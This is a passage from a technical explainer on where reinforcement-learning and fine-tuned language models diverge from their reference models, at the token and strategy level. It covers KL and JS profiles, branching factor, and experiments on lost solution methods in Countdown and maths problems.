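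Rewards for correct answers have a different effect, because the same strategy can succeed or fail. Suppose a model solves an equation by algebra half the time and by trial and error the other half. Algebra succeeds in 90% of attempts, and trial and error succeeds in 45%. At $\beta$ = 0.1, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, $V$ is about twice as high after the first step of algebra as after the first step of trial and error. The optimal model therefore uses algebra two-thirds of the time and trial and error the rest. It loses little reward by keeping the weaker strategy, because it also steers away from the failures within it.

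That steering also adds KL divergence. Of the 0.39 nats in total, only 0.06 comes from the choice of strategy. The other 0.33 comes from later tokens, wherever an attempt can go right or wrong. So even at the optimum, a reward for correctness concentrates the divergence at the choice of strategy only if the strategy largely determines whether the answer is correct.

The result depends on averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ rather than the reward itself. Zhang shows that a training rule has a different target if it adjusts each token according to its average reward under the current model. In this example, one such adjustment at $\beta$ = 0.1 would make algebra about 90 ($e^{4.5}$) times as likely as trial and error, instead of twice as likely.

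### Equal rewards keep their proportions

As noted earlier, equally rewarded plots keep their original proportions at the optimum. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove a version of this for a training process. In their model, several options have reward 1 and one has reward 0. Training combines REINFORCE, which samples an option and makes it more likely in proportion to its reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the initial probabilities.

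They show that if this process converges, the good options end up in their initial proportions. At convergence, the gradient is zero for every option, so options with equal reward must all have grown by the same factor. For example, three good options that start at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, with the bad one at 0.2, finish close to 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 when $\beta$ is small.

The theorem does not establish whether the process converges. It also implies that this kind of penalty can preserve variety among good options but cannot add any, and the starting model may already have little variety. In experiments by Dang and colleagues, longer supervised fine-tuning led Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each grade-school maths problem.

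At the optimum, the model loses plots only if their rewards differ, but the difference can be small. A plot that the reference model writes once in 100 stories reaches half of all stories once its reward advantage is 4.6 times $\beta$. That is 0.46 at $\beta$ = 0.1 and only 0.023 at $\beta$ = 0.005, the value in the early part of the database-query training run described earlier. To keep 100 plots at similar frequencies with a penalty this weak, a reward model would have to score them all within a few thousandths of one another, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. Slightly higher scores for hopeful endings could be enough to make the frequencies uneven.

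### How early imbalances compound

Without a penalty, training can lose good options that earn exactly the same reward. Dang and colleagues give each option a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. When REINFORCE samples a good option, it raises that option's score and lowers the others. If option $i$ has probability $p_i$, the step size is $\eta$ and the bad option has probability $p_{\text{bad}}$, the expected change in a good option's score is

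$$\eta\, p_i\, p_{\text{bad}}.$$

Suppose "keeper" has probability 0.6, "captain" has 0.2, and an opening that never earns a reward has 0.2. "Keeper" and "captain" lead to equally good stories, but the program samples "keeper" three times as often and so reinforces it three times as often. The expected gain is 0.12$\eta$ for "keeper" and 0.04$\eta$ for "captain", so the ratio of their probabilities grows from its initial value of 3.

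This drift disappears as the bad opening dies out, but random variation remains. Each draw of "keeper" still makes "keeper" a little more likely, and each draw of "captain" does the same for "captain". The probabilities can settle only when one opening has all of the probability. Dang and colleagues prove that, for a small enough step size, training converges to this outcome with probability 1. Their proof also covers a simplified version of GRPO, a common method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The theorem describes the limit of endless training on a handful of options, so we can't infer from it how far a real training run gets.

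In a language model, the effect could extend past the opening, because only stories that begin with "captain" train the model on what follows "captain". If more training improves keeper stories, they may start to receive higher reward than captain stories instead of the same reward. Even the optimal policy under a KL penalty would then no longer keep the original proportions.

The penalty opposes the drift, but only weakly for options that have almost vanished. In the setup of Dang and colleagues, its pull on an option's score is proportional to the option's current probability. Suppose two plots started at a probability of 0.01 and the KL divergence from the initial distribution is 1 nat. The pull on a plot that has fallen to 0.0001 is about 15 times weaker than on one that has fallen to 0.005, although the rarer plot has much further to recover.

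Trained models may not reach the optimum even without sampling noise. Dymetman found that exact gradient training at small $\beta$ collapsed in a toy model that could represent the optimum, and that starting from a solution for a larger $\beta$ reduced the collapse. In other cases, training gets fairly close to the optimum. Mu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on simulated web tasks small enough to compute the optimum exactly. Depending on the setup, training removed 69% to 90% of the initial squared error in the model's preferences between actions.

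Early divergence may also have a cause unrelated to plot. In a base model, later tokens largely follow from the text before them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that next-token probabilities at late positions therefore respond only weakly to changes in the model's weights. An update from the base model then mostly changes the early tokens, such as those that begin a refusal, whatever the training objective. By this argument, a late token should change little even if that token decides the plot, whereas the formula for the optimum puts the divergence wherever the plot turns.

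### Many small shifts in one direction

A story can also become a tragedy gradually, through hundreds of word choices that each make it slightly darker. Suppose that at each of 500 positions the reference model chooses between a sombre word and a neutral one with equal probability, and the aligned model chooses the sombre word 56.7% of the time. The KL is 0.009 nats at every position, so no single token stands out, but the total is 4.5 nats, nearly the same as for the favoured plot among 100. If readers find a story sad when it has at least 267 sombre words, about 7% of the reference model's stories are sad, compared with 94% of the aligned model's.

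The formula gives exactly this behaviour for the optimal model if each sombre word adds 0.027 to the reward and $\beta$ is 0.1, because each such word multiplies $V$ by the same factor relative to the neutral one. The formula places the divergence where the prospects for reward change, and a reward for tone changes them throughout the story. Whether divergence gathers at a few tokens therefore depends on the reward and on how stories take shape, as well as on the penalty.

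The shifts must also agree in direction to change the proportion of sad stories much. If the aligned model preferred the sombre word at half the positions and the neutral word at the other half, by the same margin, the total would still be 4.5 nats. But the expected number of sombre words would again be 250, and the proportion of sad stories would barely move. KL divergence accumulates whichever way the shifts point, so we can't conclude from a steady low value along a response that the small shifts have changed anything a reader would notice.

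Averaging the per-token KL separately at each position can show whether divergence is concentrated or diffuse. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, does this and reports that divergence from the base model stays high through both the reasoning and the final answer on safety prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports an intermediate pattern for a model that writes an assessment of a request before an explicit decision token. Its divergence from an unaligned version is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Both papers use models trained to avoid the usual dependence on the first few tokens of a refusal. Their results show that early concentration is not inevitable, but give little evidence about ordinary stories.

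However, averaging KL by position can mislead. If the plot is settled at token 20 in one story and at token 180 in another, averaging flattens the peaks and makes the divergence look diffuse. It is safer to rank the tokens within each response by their KL and measure the share of the total that comes from the top few per cent. Even a high share would not prove that those tokens determine the plot, since a new habit of opening with a greeting would also produce a high share.

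Exchanging openings between the models tests this directly. In one test, the reference model writes the first 50 tokens and the aligned model finishes the story. If the opening determines the plot and the models' predictions match afterwards, the full range of plots should return. In the gradual example, the aligned model would keep adding sombre words, and about 89% of the stories would still be sad. In the reverse test, the reference model continues from the aligned model's opening. The range of plots should stay narrow if the opening determines the plot, but only about 12% of stories would be sad if the shift is gradual.

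## At which tokens do trained models differ from their reference?

After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a model differs noticeably from its base model at a small minority of tokens, somewhat more often near the start of a response. Supervised fine-tuning changes a much larger share of tokens, throughout the response. Most of the measurements use the pretrained base model as the reference. They come mainly from mathematics, safety prompts and general questions, so they give only indirect evidence about plots.

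### Ranking one model's tokens under the other

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced a way to find the tokens that alignment has changed. The aligned model answers a question by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. At each position, the base model receives the same question and the answer so far. The position is "unshifted" if the aligned model's token ranks first in the base model's probabilities, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower.

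Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal. Fewer than 8% were shifted in any of the three pairs of models that Lin and colleagues compared. One pair was Llama-2 and its chat version, which was trained with RLHF, while the aligned models in the other two pairs had only supervised fine-tuning. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank", "Hello", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about dogs, "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight were unshifted.

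The average KL divergence also fell over the course of the response, and the base model's probability for the aligned model's token rose until it was close to 1 at the end. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mainly teaches a base model the style of an assistant, while the knowledge in the answers comes from pretraining.

Rank is a crude measure of changes in variety. If a reference model produces one plot half the time and 1,000 rarer plots otherwise, an aligned model that produces only the common plot always picks the reference model's top token where the plots branch. The position therefore counts as unshifted even though the variety is gone. A position's rank category can also change when the distribution barely does. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and alignment swaps them, the position becomes marginal, although the KL divergence there is only 0.0008 nats.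 Greedy decoding also gives only one response per question, so it can't show whether fifty responses would share a plot.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured the KL divergence between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B at each token position. They used a fixed set of harmful answers, which a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards had written in response to 330 harmful instructions. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The researchers described most of the KL "budget" as going to these opening tokens.

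The formula for the optimal model would suggest this pattern. If the reward depends mostly on whether a response refuses, and the first words settle that, the divergence should be concentrated in the first words. But neither model wrote the texts used for the measurement. The chat model would seldom produce a text that begins to comply with a harmful request, so the later positions of such a text carry almost no weight in reverse KL. The profile therefore can't show how the total divergence is distributed across positions in the refusals that the chat model writes.

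### Sparse changes after reinforcement learning

*Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team's study of mathematical reasoning, avoids this problem by measuring on text that the trained model wrote. Its measure is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, let $M$ be their average. Then

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

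The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two models doesn't depend on their order, never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), and stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. The team needed the last property because it compared the distributions after top-p truncation, which discards the least likely tokens.

In the earlier "keeper" and "captain" example, the JS divergence is 0.102, just above the team's threshold of 0.1 for high divergence. The small shift to 0.52 and 0.48 gives 0.0002. Because of the ceiling, adding up JS values over a sequence doesn't give the sequence KL. If the base model wrote a token once in 100 times and training makes it certain, the JS divergence is 0.67 and the KL divergence is 4.6 nats. If the base model wrote it once in 10,000 times, the JS divergence is only slightly higher, at 0.69, but the KL divergence doubles to 9.2 nats.

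The main experiment compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by RLVR. One came from SimpleRL, which uses GRPO, and the other from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability at each update. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, and the team computed the trained and base models' next-token probabilities at each position in those responses. The divergence was near zero at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL and over 83% for DAPO.

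So most positions stayed almost unchanged even without a penalty. The gap between the two methods is only weak evidence that a penalty makes the changes sparser still, because the methods differ in other ways and DAPO raised accuracy much further. For a cleaner comparison, the team trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO on the same data, with different limits on how far one update could raise a token's probability. The tighter limit left more positions untouched, but the most divergent positions diverged further than under the looser limit.

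Even if a model differs from its reference at only a few tokens, the KL over the whole response can be large. In a response of 1,000 tokens, 2% is 20 tokens. If the KL at each of them were 0.368 nats, as in the "keeper" and "captain" example, the sequence KL would be 7.4 nats, well over the 4.6 nats needed to reduce 100 equally likely plots to one. The average per token would be only 0.0074 nats.

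**Position.** The team divided each token's position by the length of its response, to compare responses of different lengths. Average divergence was highest near the start, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team links the early peak to high-level choices about how to proceed, and the late rise to the format of the answer and the decision to stop. Individual responses varied widely around this average, with high-divergence tokens appearing sporadically throughout. "Early" covers far more text here than in the safety profile of Qi and colleagues, because the first 5% of a 2,000-token solution is 100 tokens.

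Where the base and trained models agreed on the next token, the base model was usually confident. SimpleRL mostly changed predictions where the base model was uncertain, whereas DAPO also changed some confident ones.

Variety shrinks at positions where the base model spread its probability over several tokens and the trained model concentrates it on one or a few. Where the base model already gave one token 99% of the probability, there was almost no variety to lose, even if the trained model gives most of its probability to a different token.

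At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the trained model's first choice was usually a token the base model already ranked highly. It was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases it was also the base model's first choice, and training had changed only its probability. About 5% of these first choices had a base probability below 0.01 under DAPO, and almost none did under SimpleRL.

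Training therefore mostly selects among continuations that the base model would sometimes have written. The chosen token gains probability that other tokens lose, and many of those were also plausible. We would expect a model to lose alternatives this way, but the same shift occurs when it comes to use one synonym more than others.

A token's identity did not predict its divergence well. "The" was one of the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet the models agreed at most positions where it occurred. Numerals and operators dominated the low-divergence positions.

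In a comparison on the same base model, the version trained with supervised fine-tuning had many more high-divergence positions than the DAPO version. Its divergence was still highest near the start of the response but stayed elevated throughout. The changes were mainly at positions where the base model had been uncertain, and the fine-tuned model's entropy there was substantially lower. One would expect this pattern from a loss of variety, though the team cautions that the base model may simply be more uncertain on fine-tuned text. The pattern also fits the earlier finding by Fortier and colleagues that responses were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning.

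The concentration builds up during training. The team measured divergence at intermediate checkpoints of a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, always on the final model's responses. Divergence rose throughout, fastest at the positions that already diverged most. The set of divergent tokens grew more similar to the final set gradually, then sharply near the end of the run.

### Swapping tokens between the models

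To test whether the few divergent positions matter, the team had one model write the response and the other supply tokens at those positions. In one direction, the base model writes, but when the JS divergence between the two models exceeds a threshold, the trained model supplies the next token. The base model then continues from that token. In the other direction, the roles are reversed. The team can also limit the number of swaps, after which the main model finishes the response alone.

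On AIME 2024, the base model solved 8.2% of problems. Replacing about 38 tokens per response with tokens from the SimpleRL model raised this to over 25%, matching the SimpleRL model. In the other direction, about 29 tokens from the base model lowered the SimpleRL model's score from 25.5% to under 8.3%. These counts exclude swaps that left the token unchanged.

| Problems | Trained model | Main writer | Swapped tokens per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
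|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
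| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Part of this result follows from sparsity alone. Where the two models agree, either can supply the token, so a program that uses the trained model's token wherever they disagree nearly reproduces the trained model. The limited-swap runs are more informative. Accuracy rose steadily as the program allowed more swaps, and even the first few helped. Swapping in the other direction lowered accuracy just as smoothly.

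This pattern looks more like the earlier example of algebra versus trial and error than like a single branching token that determines the rest of the response. In that example, rewarding correct answers put most of the divergence on later steps that could go right or wrong.

The experiment measures accuracy, not diversity. A model that solves 25% of problems could use one method for each or ten, with the same accuracy. Measuring diversity would require sampling many responses from the mixed model and counting the solution methods. The experiment does show that small local changes can redirect a whole response, even at tokens that don't look like decisions. Most of the base model's replacement tokens were sensible, and a human reader would often have thought them interchangeable with the originals, yet they led to different reasoning.

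The team also tried weighting the training signal by how much each token's distribution had changed since the previous update. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.5% over three competitions with ordinary DAPO, 45.1% with extra weight on the tokens that had changed most, and 44.9% with extra weight on those that had changed least. Because opposite weightings helped almost equally, this experiment doesn't show that the divergent tokens were the source of the gains.

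### How many next tokens are plausible

KL and JS divergence compare two models. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, instead measured how open each model's own choices are, using what they call the branching factor:

$$B = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\, H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\Big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses to prompt $x$ and $N$ is the response length. A model that always chose between $B$ equally likely tokens would have $B^N$ possible responses, and the definition picks the $B$ for which this number matches the model's actual entropy. A branching factor of 1 means that the model writes a fixed text, and a branching factor of 2 means that each choice is on average as open as a coin toss.

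Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1, after discarding the unlikely tokens outside the top 90% of probability. For long responses they replaced the exact entropy with the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which takes less computation and approaches the same value as length grows. Their main comparison covered base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 on multiple-choice questions, news writing, stories and other tasks. The branching factor was usually two to five times lower in the aligned models, and at the beginning of a response it could be ten times lower, for example 1.2 instead of 12.

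They also measured how the branching factor changed between training stages on story prompts. In one open training pipeline, it fell from 4.05 in the base model to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. It fell less in a version that repeated DPO with fresh preference data. In OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the stage that reduced the branching factor more depended on model size. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.9% and 25.6% in the 13-billion-parameter model.

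Most of this decline must be in wording. Lowering the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35 removes 0.54 nats of entropy per token, or about 270 nats over a 500-token story. Going from ten equally likely plots to one removes only 2.3 nats. On its own, this would lower the story's branching factor by less than half a per cent, too little to notice. The lower branching factor shows that aligned models write with much less freedom from word to word, but it is almost no evidence of how many plots are left.

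Branching factor also can't replace KL divergence. If a base model always opened with "The" and the aligned model always opened with "Sure", the branching factor at the first token would be 1 for both models, but the KL divergence would be very large.

The branching factor also tended to fall during a response in both base and aligned models, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To find the cause, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at that point and then declined again. They concluded that continuing their own text narrows models' choices, and that alignment lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early decline steeper.

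This may partly explain early peaks in KL divergence. In all these models, the next-token distribution is most spread out at the start of a response. Later, the base and aligned models often put nearly all their probability on the same token, so their divergence is small unless training has overridden a confident prediction. An early peak could therefore appear even if training affected all tokens in the same way.

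The decline is reversible. Yang and colleagues gave models a task with a partial plan, followed by a message from the environment. When the message invalidated part of the plan, or was random noise, the next step was more open than when everything had gone as expected. The effect was smaller in heavily aligned models. In long tasks with outside feedback, a response may therefore still be able to change direction at several points.

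Another experiment tested how little it takes to narrow a base model's output. The base version of Llama-3-70B wrote the responses, but whenever its top token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came near the beginning of the response, and the branching factor dropped quickly after them. A few words in an assistant's style were evidently enough to narrow the base model's choice of next tokens, but the experiment did not count distinct answers.

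### Does the divergence always come early?

The dense pattern after supervised fine-tuning in *Sparse but Critical* shows that divergence isn't confined to the opening. Of two studies from 2026, one places the commitment later in the response, and the other examines whether position is the relevant factor.

The *ShallowDefend* profile described earlier, which peaks near a written decision to comply or refuse, compares a model before and after training. Both versions had a system prompt that asks for an assessment and a decision before the reply. Both diverged sharply from the original model without the prompt at the first token, and the divergence stayed high for the whole response.

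The high plateau comes mostly from the prompt. The researchers measured all the divergences on the original model's response, which starts answering at once, while a model with the prompt is likely to begin with an assessment. Using this text also makes the peak weaker evidence than it seems. The peak coincides with the place the researchers marked for the decision, but they took that place from responses that the other models wrote themselves. The original model answered without the prompt, so its response would not be expected to contain a decision line, and the measured text had no decision at the peak. The starting models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, were already aligned, so the profile describes an additional round of safety training.

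Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, separated the effect of a token's position from that of its identity. They had the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B answer 500 harmful prompts and computed a symmetric KL divergence at each token between this model and a copy that had received a safety instruction. The divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about the 30th, much as in the profile of Qi and colleagues.

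They then took the ten tokens with the highest divergence and split each value into two parts, the average divergence at that token's positions and the excess specific to the token. The excess was much larger. It was greatest for words that begin to comply with a request, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and for markers of structured output, such as "Title" and the asterisks for bold type. This suggests that the first tokens diverge largely because a model starts to comply there, not just because of their position.

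Choosing the ten tokens with the highest divergence guarantees that they exceed the average for their positions, so the measured excess is probably too large. The comparison is also between one model with and without an instruction, so it shows how the instruction changes the model's predictions rather than how training changes them.

Fu and colleagues also compared the instructed copy with a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on safe responses. The divergence remained high across the whole response, including the early tokens. The instructed copy was the target here, not the reference, so the high divergence means that fine-tuning failed to reproduce the target's behaviour. It doesn't measure how much fine-tuning changed the model, so it isn't evidence that training changed every token.

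## Does a change at the opening account for lost strategies and plots?

In a small arithmetic task, a change at the opening accounts for much of the loss of strategies. After reinforcement learning, the model stops beginning its answers in certain ways, but it can often still complete those answers when given the first step. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for stories, and indirect evidence suggests that the opening explains only part of the loss of plots.

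### A task with a complete list of solutions

The token-swapping experiments measured only accuracy, so they could not show whether training removes solution methods. Zhou and Li counted methods using Countdown, a puzzle that gives a target and three or four numbers. A solution must reach the target by using each number exactly once with the four basic operations. If the numbers are 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target is 24, both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 work. A program lists every valid solution, treating those that differ only in the order of a sum or product as the same. Solution coverage is the share of this list that appears in a fixed number of samples, here 320 per problem.

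The researchers group solutions into families by their first number and first operation, so the two solutions above both belong to the "4 ×" family. The program found 379 families across 150 problems, or about 2.5 per problem. For a problem $x$ and a family $b$, the probability of a correct answer through that family has two factors:

$$\pi(\text{solve via } b \mid x) = \pi(b \mid x)\; \pi(\text{valid completion} \mid x, b).$$

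The first factor is the probability that the model opens with the family, which Zhou and Li call access. The second is the probability that it then reaches the target, which they call execution. A family can disappear from the samples if either factor falls.

They examined two training runs. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and no KL penalty, and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps up to step 275. For the other, they used public checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with GRPO, and tested them on 135 problems after removing any that could have been in the training data.

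| Run | Checkpoint | Accuracy of a single attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Base model | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.097 |
| PPO | Step 25 | 0.005 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| PPO | Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.337 |
| PPO | Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.152 |
| PPO | Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.111 |
| GRPO | Step 25 | 0.121 | 0.633 | 0.467 |
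| GRPO | Step 450 | 0.429 | 0.570 | 0.268 |

Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, the average number of correct answers per problem, out of 320, rose from about 16 to about 91, but those answers covered only a third as many of the valid solutions.

Step 50 is the baseline because fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs gave an answer in the required format, which makes its low coverage a poor guide to the solutions it could find. But coverage also peaked at step 50, and the final model's coverage is slightly higher than the base model's. The two-thirds drop is therefore measured from an early stage of the same run, not from a base or supervised fine-tuned reference model.

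Coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286 even on the 58 problems that the model solved at both checkpoints. Another 33 problems had a solution at step 50 but none at step 275, even when the researchers sampled up to 2,048 answers for each. The later model gave no readable answers to those 33 problems in the main test, so formatting failures may explain part of the loss.

The GRPO run gives the clearest sign that whole families disappear. Among correct answers, the share of families that appeared at least once fell from 0.932 to 0.571, a drop of 39%. Solution coverage fell by 43%, so the loss of families is nearly large enough to explain the loss of solutions. In the PPO run, coverage fell by 53% to 68% across the six ways of grouping solutions that the researchers tried.

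### Where the likelihood fell

To find where in a response the change occurs, Zhou and Li took 1,530 valid solutions that their program had written and computed each token's loss, the negative logarithm of its probability, under the PPO checkpoints at steps 25 and 275. Step 25 can serve as the baseline here because the model doesn't have to format an answer itself.

Before the first arithmetic operation, the loss rose by 4.50 nats per token, compared with 0.28 after it. In the GRPO run, measured on 232 solutions, it rose by 8.08 nats per token before the operation and 0.71 after it. The largest rise in the PPO run came at the token for the first number, where the average loss went from 8.6 to 16.1 nats, which corresponds to a fall in probability from about 1 in 5,400 to about 1 in 10 million.

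The increase in loss differs less between the two parts in total than per token, because the part before the first operation was only about two tokens long and the rest about eleven. The total loss rose by 8.5 nats over the first part and 3.1 over the second, so the opening accounts for roughly three-quarters of the increase.

These figures show which part of an unused solution lost the most probability. They do not measure how far the two models diverge on ordinary answers, and they are not per-token KL values. Reverse KL weights each token by how often the trained model writes it, and the later model almost never writes these solutions. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss on that token rises by 4.6 nats, but its term in the reverse KL is only −0.0005. If a model drops nine of ten equally likely openings, the reverse KL at that position approaches 2.3 nats however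 improbable the nine become, whereas the loss on them could rise by 5 nats or by 16. The figures are not a forward KL either, because the step-25 model also seldom wrote these solutions.

### Supplying the missing opening

A fall in likelihood doesn't show that the model could still finish the abandoned solutions. Zhou and Li tested whether it could by writing the opening themselves. They chose up to two families per problem in advance, then restated the problem, added a short phrase such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. They counted an answer as a success only if it was correct and belonged to the chosen family.

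At step 275, the success rate was 0.018 without a supplied opening and 0.212 with one. Also supplying the completed first calculation raised it to 0.276. In the GRPO run, supplying the opening raised the success rate from 0.104 to 0.188.

Supplying the opening almost guaranteed some increase, because the model no longer had to choose the family, so chance is a better baseline. Once the first number and operation are fixed, about 7% of the possible ways to finish reach the target, so 0.212 is about three times what random arithmetic would achieve. It is also higher than the 0.113 that the step-50 model reached from the same openings. The later model had become better at finishing these solutions while becoming less likely to start them.

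The low starting figure is partly due to the set-up, because the restated problem was evidently an unfamiliar starting point. Without a supplied opening, only 6% of the model's answers in this format were correct by any route, against 28.5% in ordinary generation. Most of the success also came from easier puzzles. On the 82 problems with four numbers, the late model completed the chosen family in only 4.9% of attempts, although chance was 1.3%.

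The most direct evidence on lost alternatives comes from 28 solution families that the model used at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When the researchers supplied the opening, the step-275 model completed these families in 52.9% of attempts and the step-50 model in 47.5%. For 24 families that the step-275 model still used, its rate was 65.8%. The samples are small and the uncertainty ranges overlap, but the step-275 model could clearly still complete solutions it had abandoned.

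The result was much weaker in a larger test, where the average success rate was 8.7% across 276 unused families from a separate pool of 800 problems. Many of these families had probably never been common, whereas the model had regularly used all 28 in the smaller test earlier in training. Alternatives that training has recently suppressed therefore seem easier to recover than ones the model rarely produced in the first place.

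In practice, an unused family is still lost to anyone who only draws more samples. Zhou and Li drew 1,024 answers per problem from the late model and split them in half. Of the 337 families missing from the first half, 336 were also missing from the second.

They also inserted openings into the late model's own failed attempts at the problems it could no longer solve. When an opening could lead to a solution, the model produced a solution in the intended family 17.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% by chance. But a bare prompt to try again led to a correct answer by any method in 11.7% of attempts, even though thousands of ordinary samples had produced none. This supports the suspicion that part of the failure on these problems came from how the model ended its answers, not how it began them.

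### Attempts to restore the lost solutions

If the model has mainly stopped choosing some openings, restoring its earlier choices should bring back the lost coverage. Zhou and Li compared several ways of doing this on 100 problems with 64 samples each.

| Change to the step-275 model | Accuracy of a single attempt | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Ask for a different valid method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
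| Force a different first operation | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Raise the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Mix in step-50 predictions during the reasoning | 0.277 | 0.124 |
| Average layers 20–28 with their step-50 weights | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Draw half the samples from the step-50 model | 0.161 | 0.211 |

Averaging part of the network's weights with those from step 50 raised coverage by 37% with no evident loss of accuracy. Drawing half the samples from the earlier checkpoint gave the highest coverage, but accuracy fell by more than 40% because the step-50 model is usually wrong. Asking the model for a different method barely helped, and extremely high temperatures helped only a little more. Across 20 decoding settings, the best coverage was 0.194, still well below the 0.337 at step 50. That setting used a temperature of 2 and had an accuracy of 0.238.

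The repairs are weaker evidence about the opening than the supplied-opening test. Averaging weights and sampling from an earlier checkpoint both alter every token the model writes. The one repair that changed only the first operation failed. Zhou and Li explain that it forced an operator without setting up a step the model could build on, unlike the phrase "Let me try: 4 *". That may be right, but changing a single token was still not enough.

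A further experiment, which needed no earlier checkpoint, divided a fixed computing budget evenly among the openings known to be workable. On 128 problems, coverage was 0.077 higher than with ordinary sampling at step 275, but no higher at step 50, when the model still varied its openings without this intervention. The method requires a list of workable openings, and no such list is available for a story or a long proof.

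### Longer problems

Ordinary mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so Zhou and Li used the first calculation in an answer as a stand-in for the opening. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained by SimpleRL on six problem sets, from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. After training, the entropy of the first calculation fell from 1.063 to 0.744 nats in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 1.207 to 0.711 nats in the 14-billion-parameter model. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts hardly changed.

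On one arithmetic problem, the SimpleRL model lost a strategy that the base model sometimes used. Henry meant to bake twice as many cookies as last year, but he baked 15 more than that, dropped 5, and had 110 left. The task is to find how many he baked last year. One can work backwards from 110, or let $x$ be last year's number and solve an equation. The base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The SimpleRL model never did so in 64 attempts, and set up the equation in 53 of them.

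The change in likelihood was again larger early in the answer on all six sets of problems, though by much less than in Countdown. On text written by the SimpleRL model, the gap between the two models was 0.06 to 0.11 nats per token larger before the end of the first calculation than after it. The gap was larger throughout a broad early phase, with no sudden jump at any one token near this boundary. The "opening" of a long solution is therefore a stretch of text in which the model settles on an approach, possibly without a single branching token.

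When the researchers gave the SimpleRL model first calculations that the base model had used and it had not, it still reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on the school problems and 71.3% on a harder set. A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model kept to the supplied approach, since it had hundreds of tokens in which to switch. Execution also becomes a larger obstacle as solutions lengthen. In a separate test on four-number Countdown problems, the late model's advantage over the step-50 model was smaller when more calculation remained.

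*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the narrowing extends past the first step. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR and looked for three-word fragments that recurred across many answers to the same problem. The number of shared algebraic fragments grew faster than the number of restatements of the problem, which come early in an answer, or of stock phrases. When the team clustered answers by these fragments, most problems had between two and four groups, so the model had not converged on one solution.

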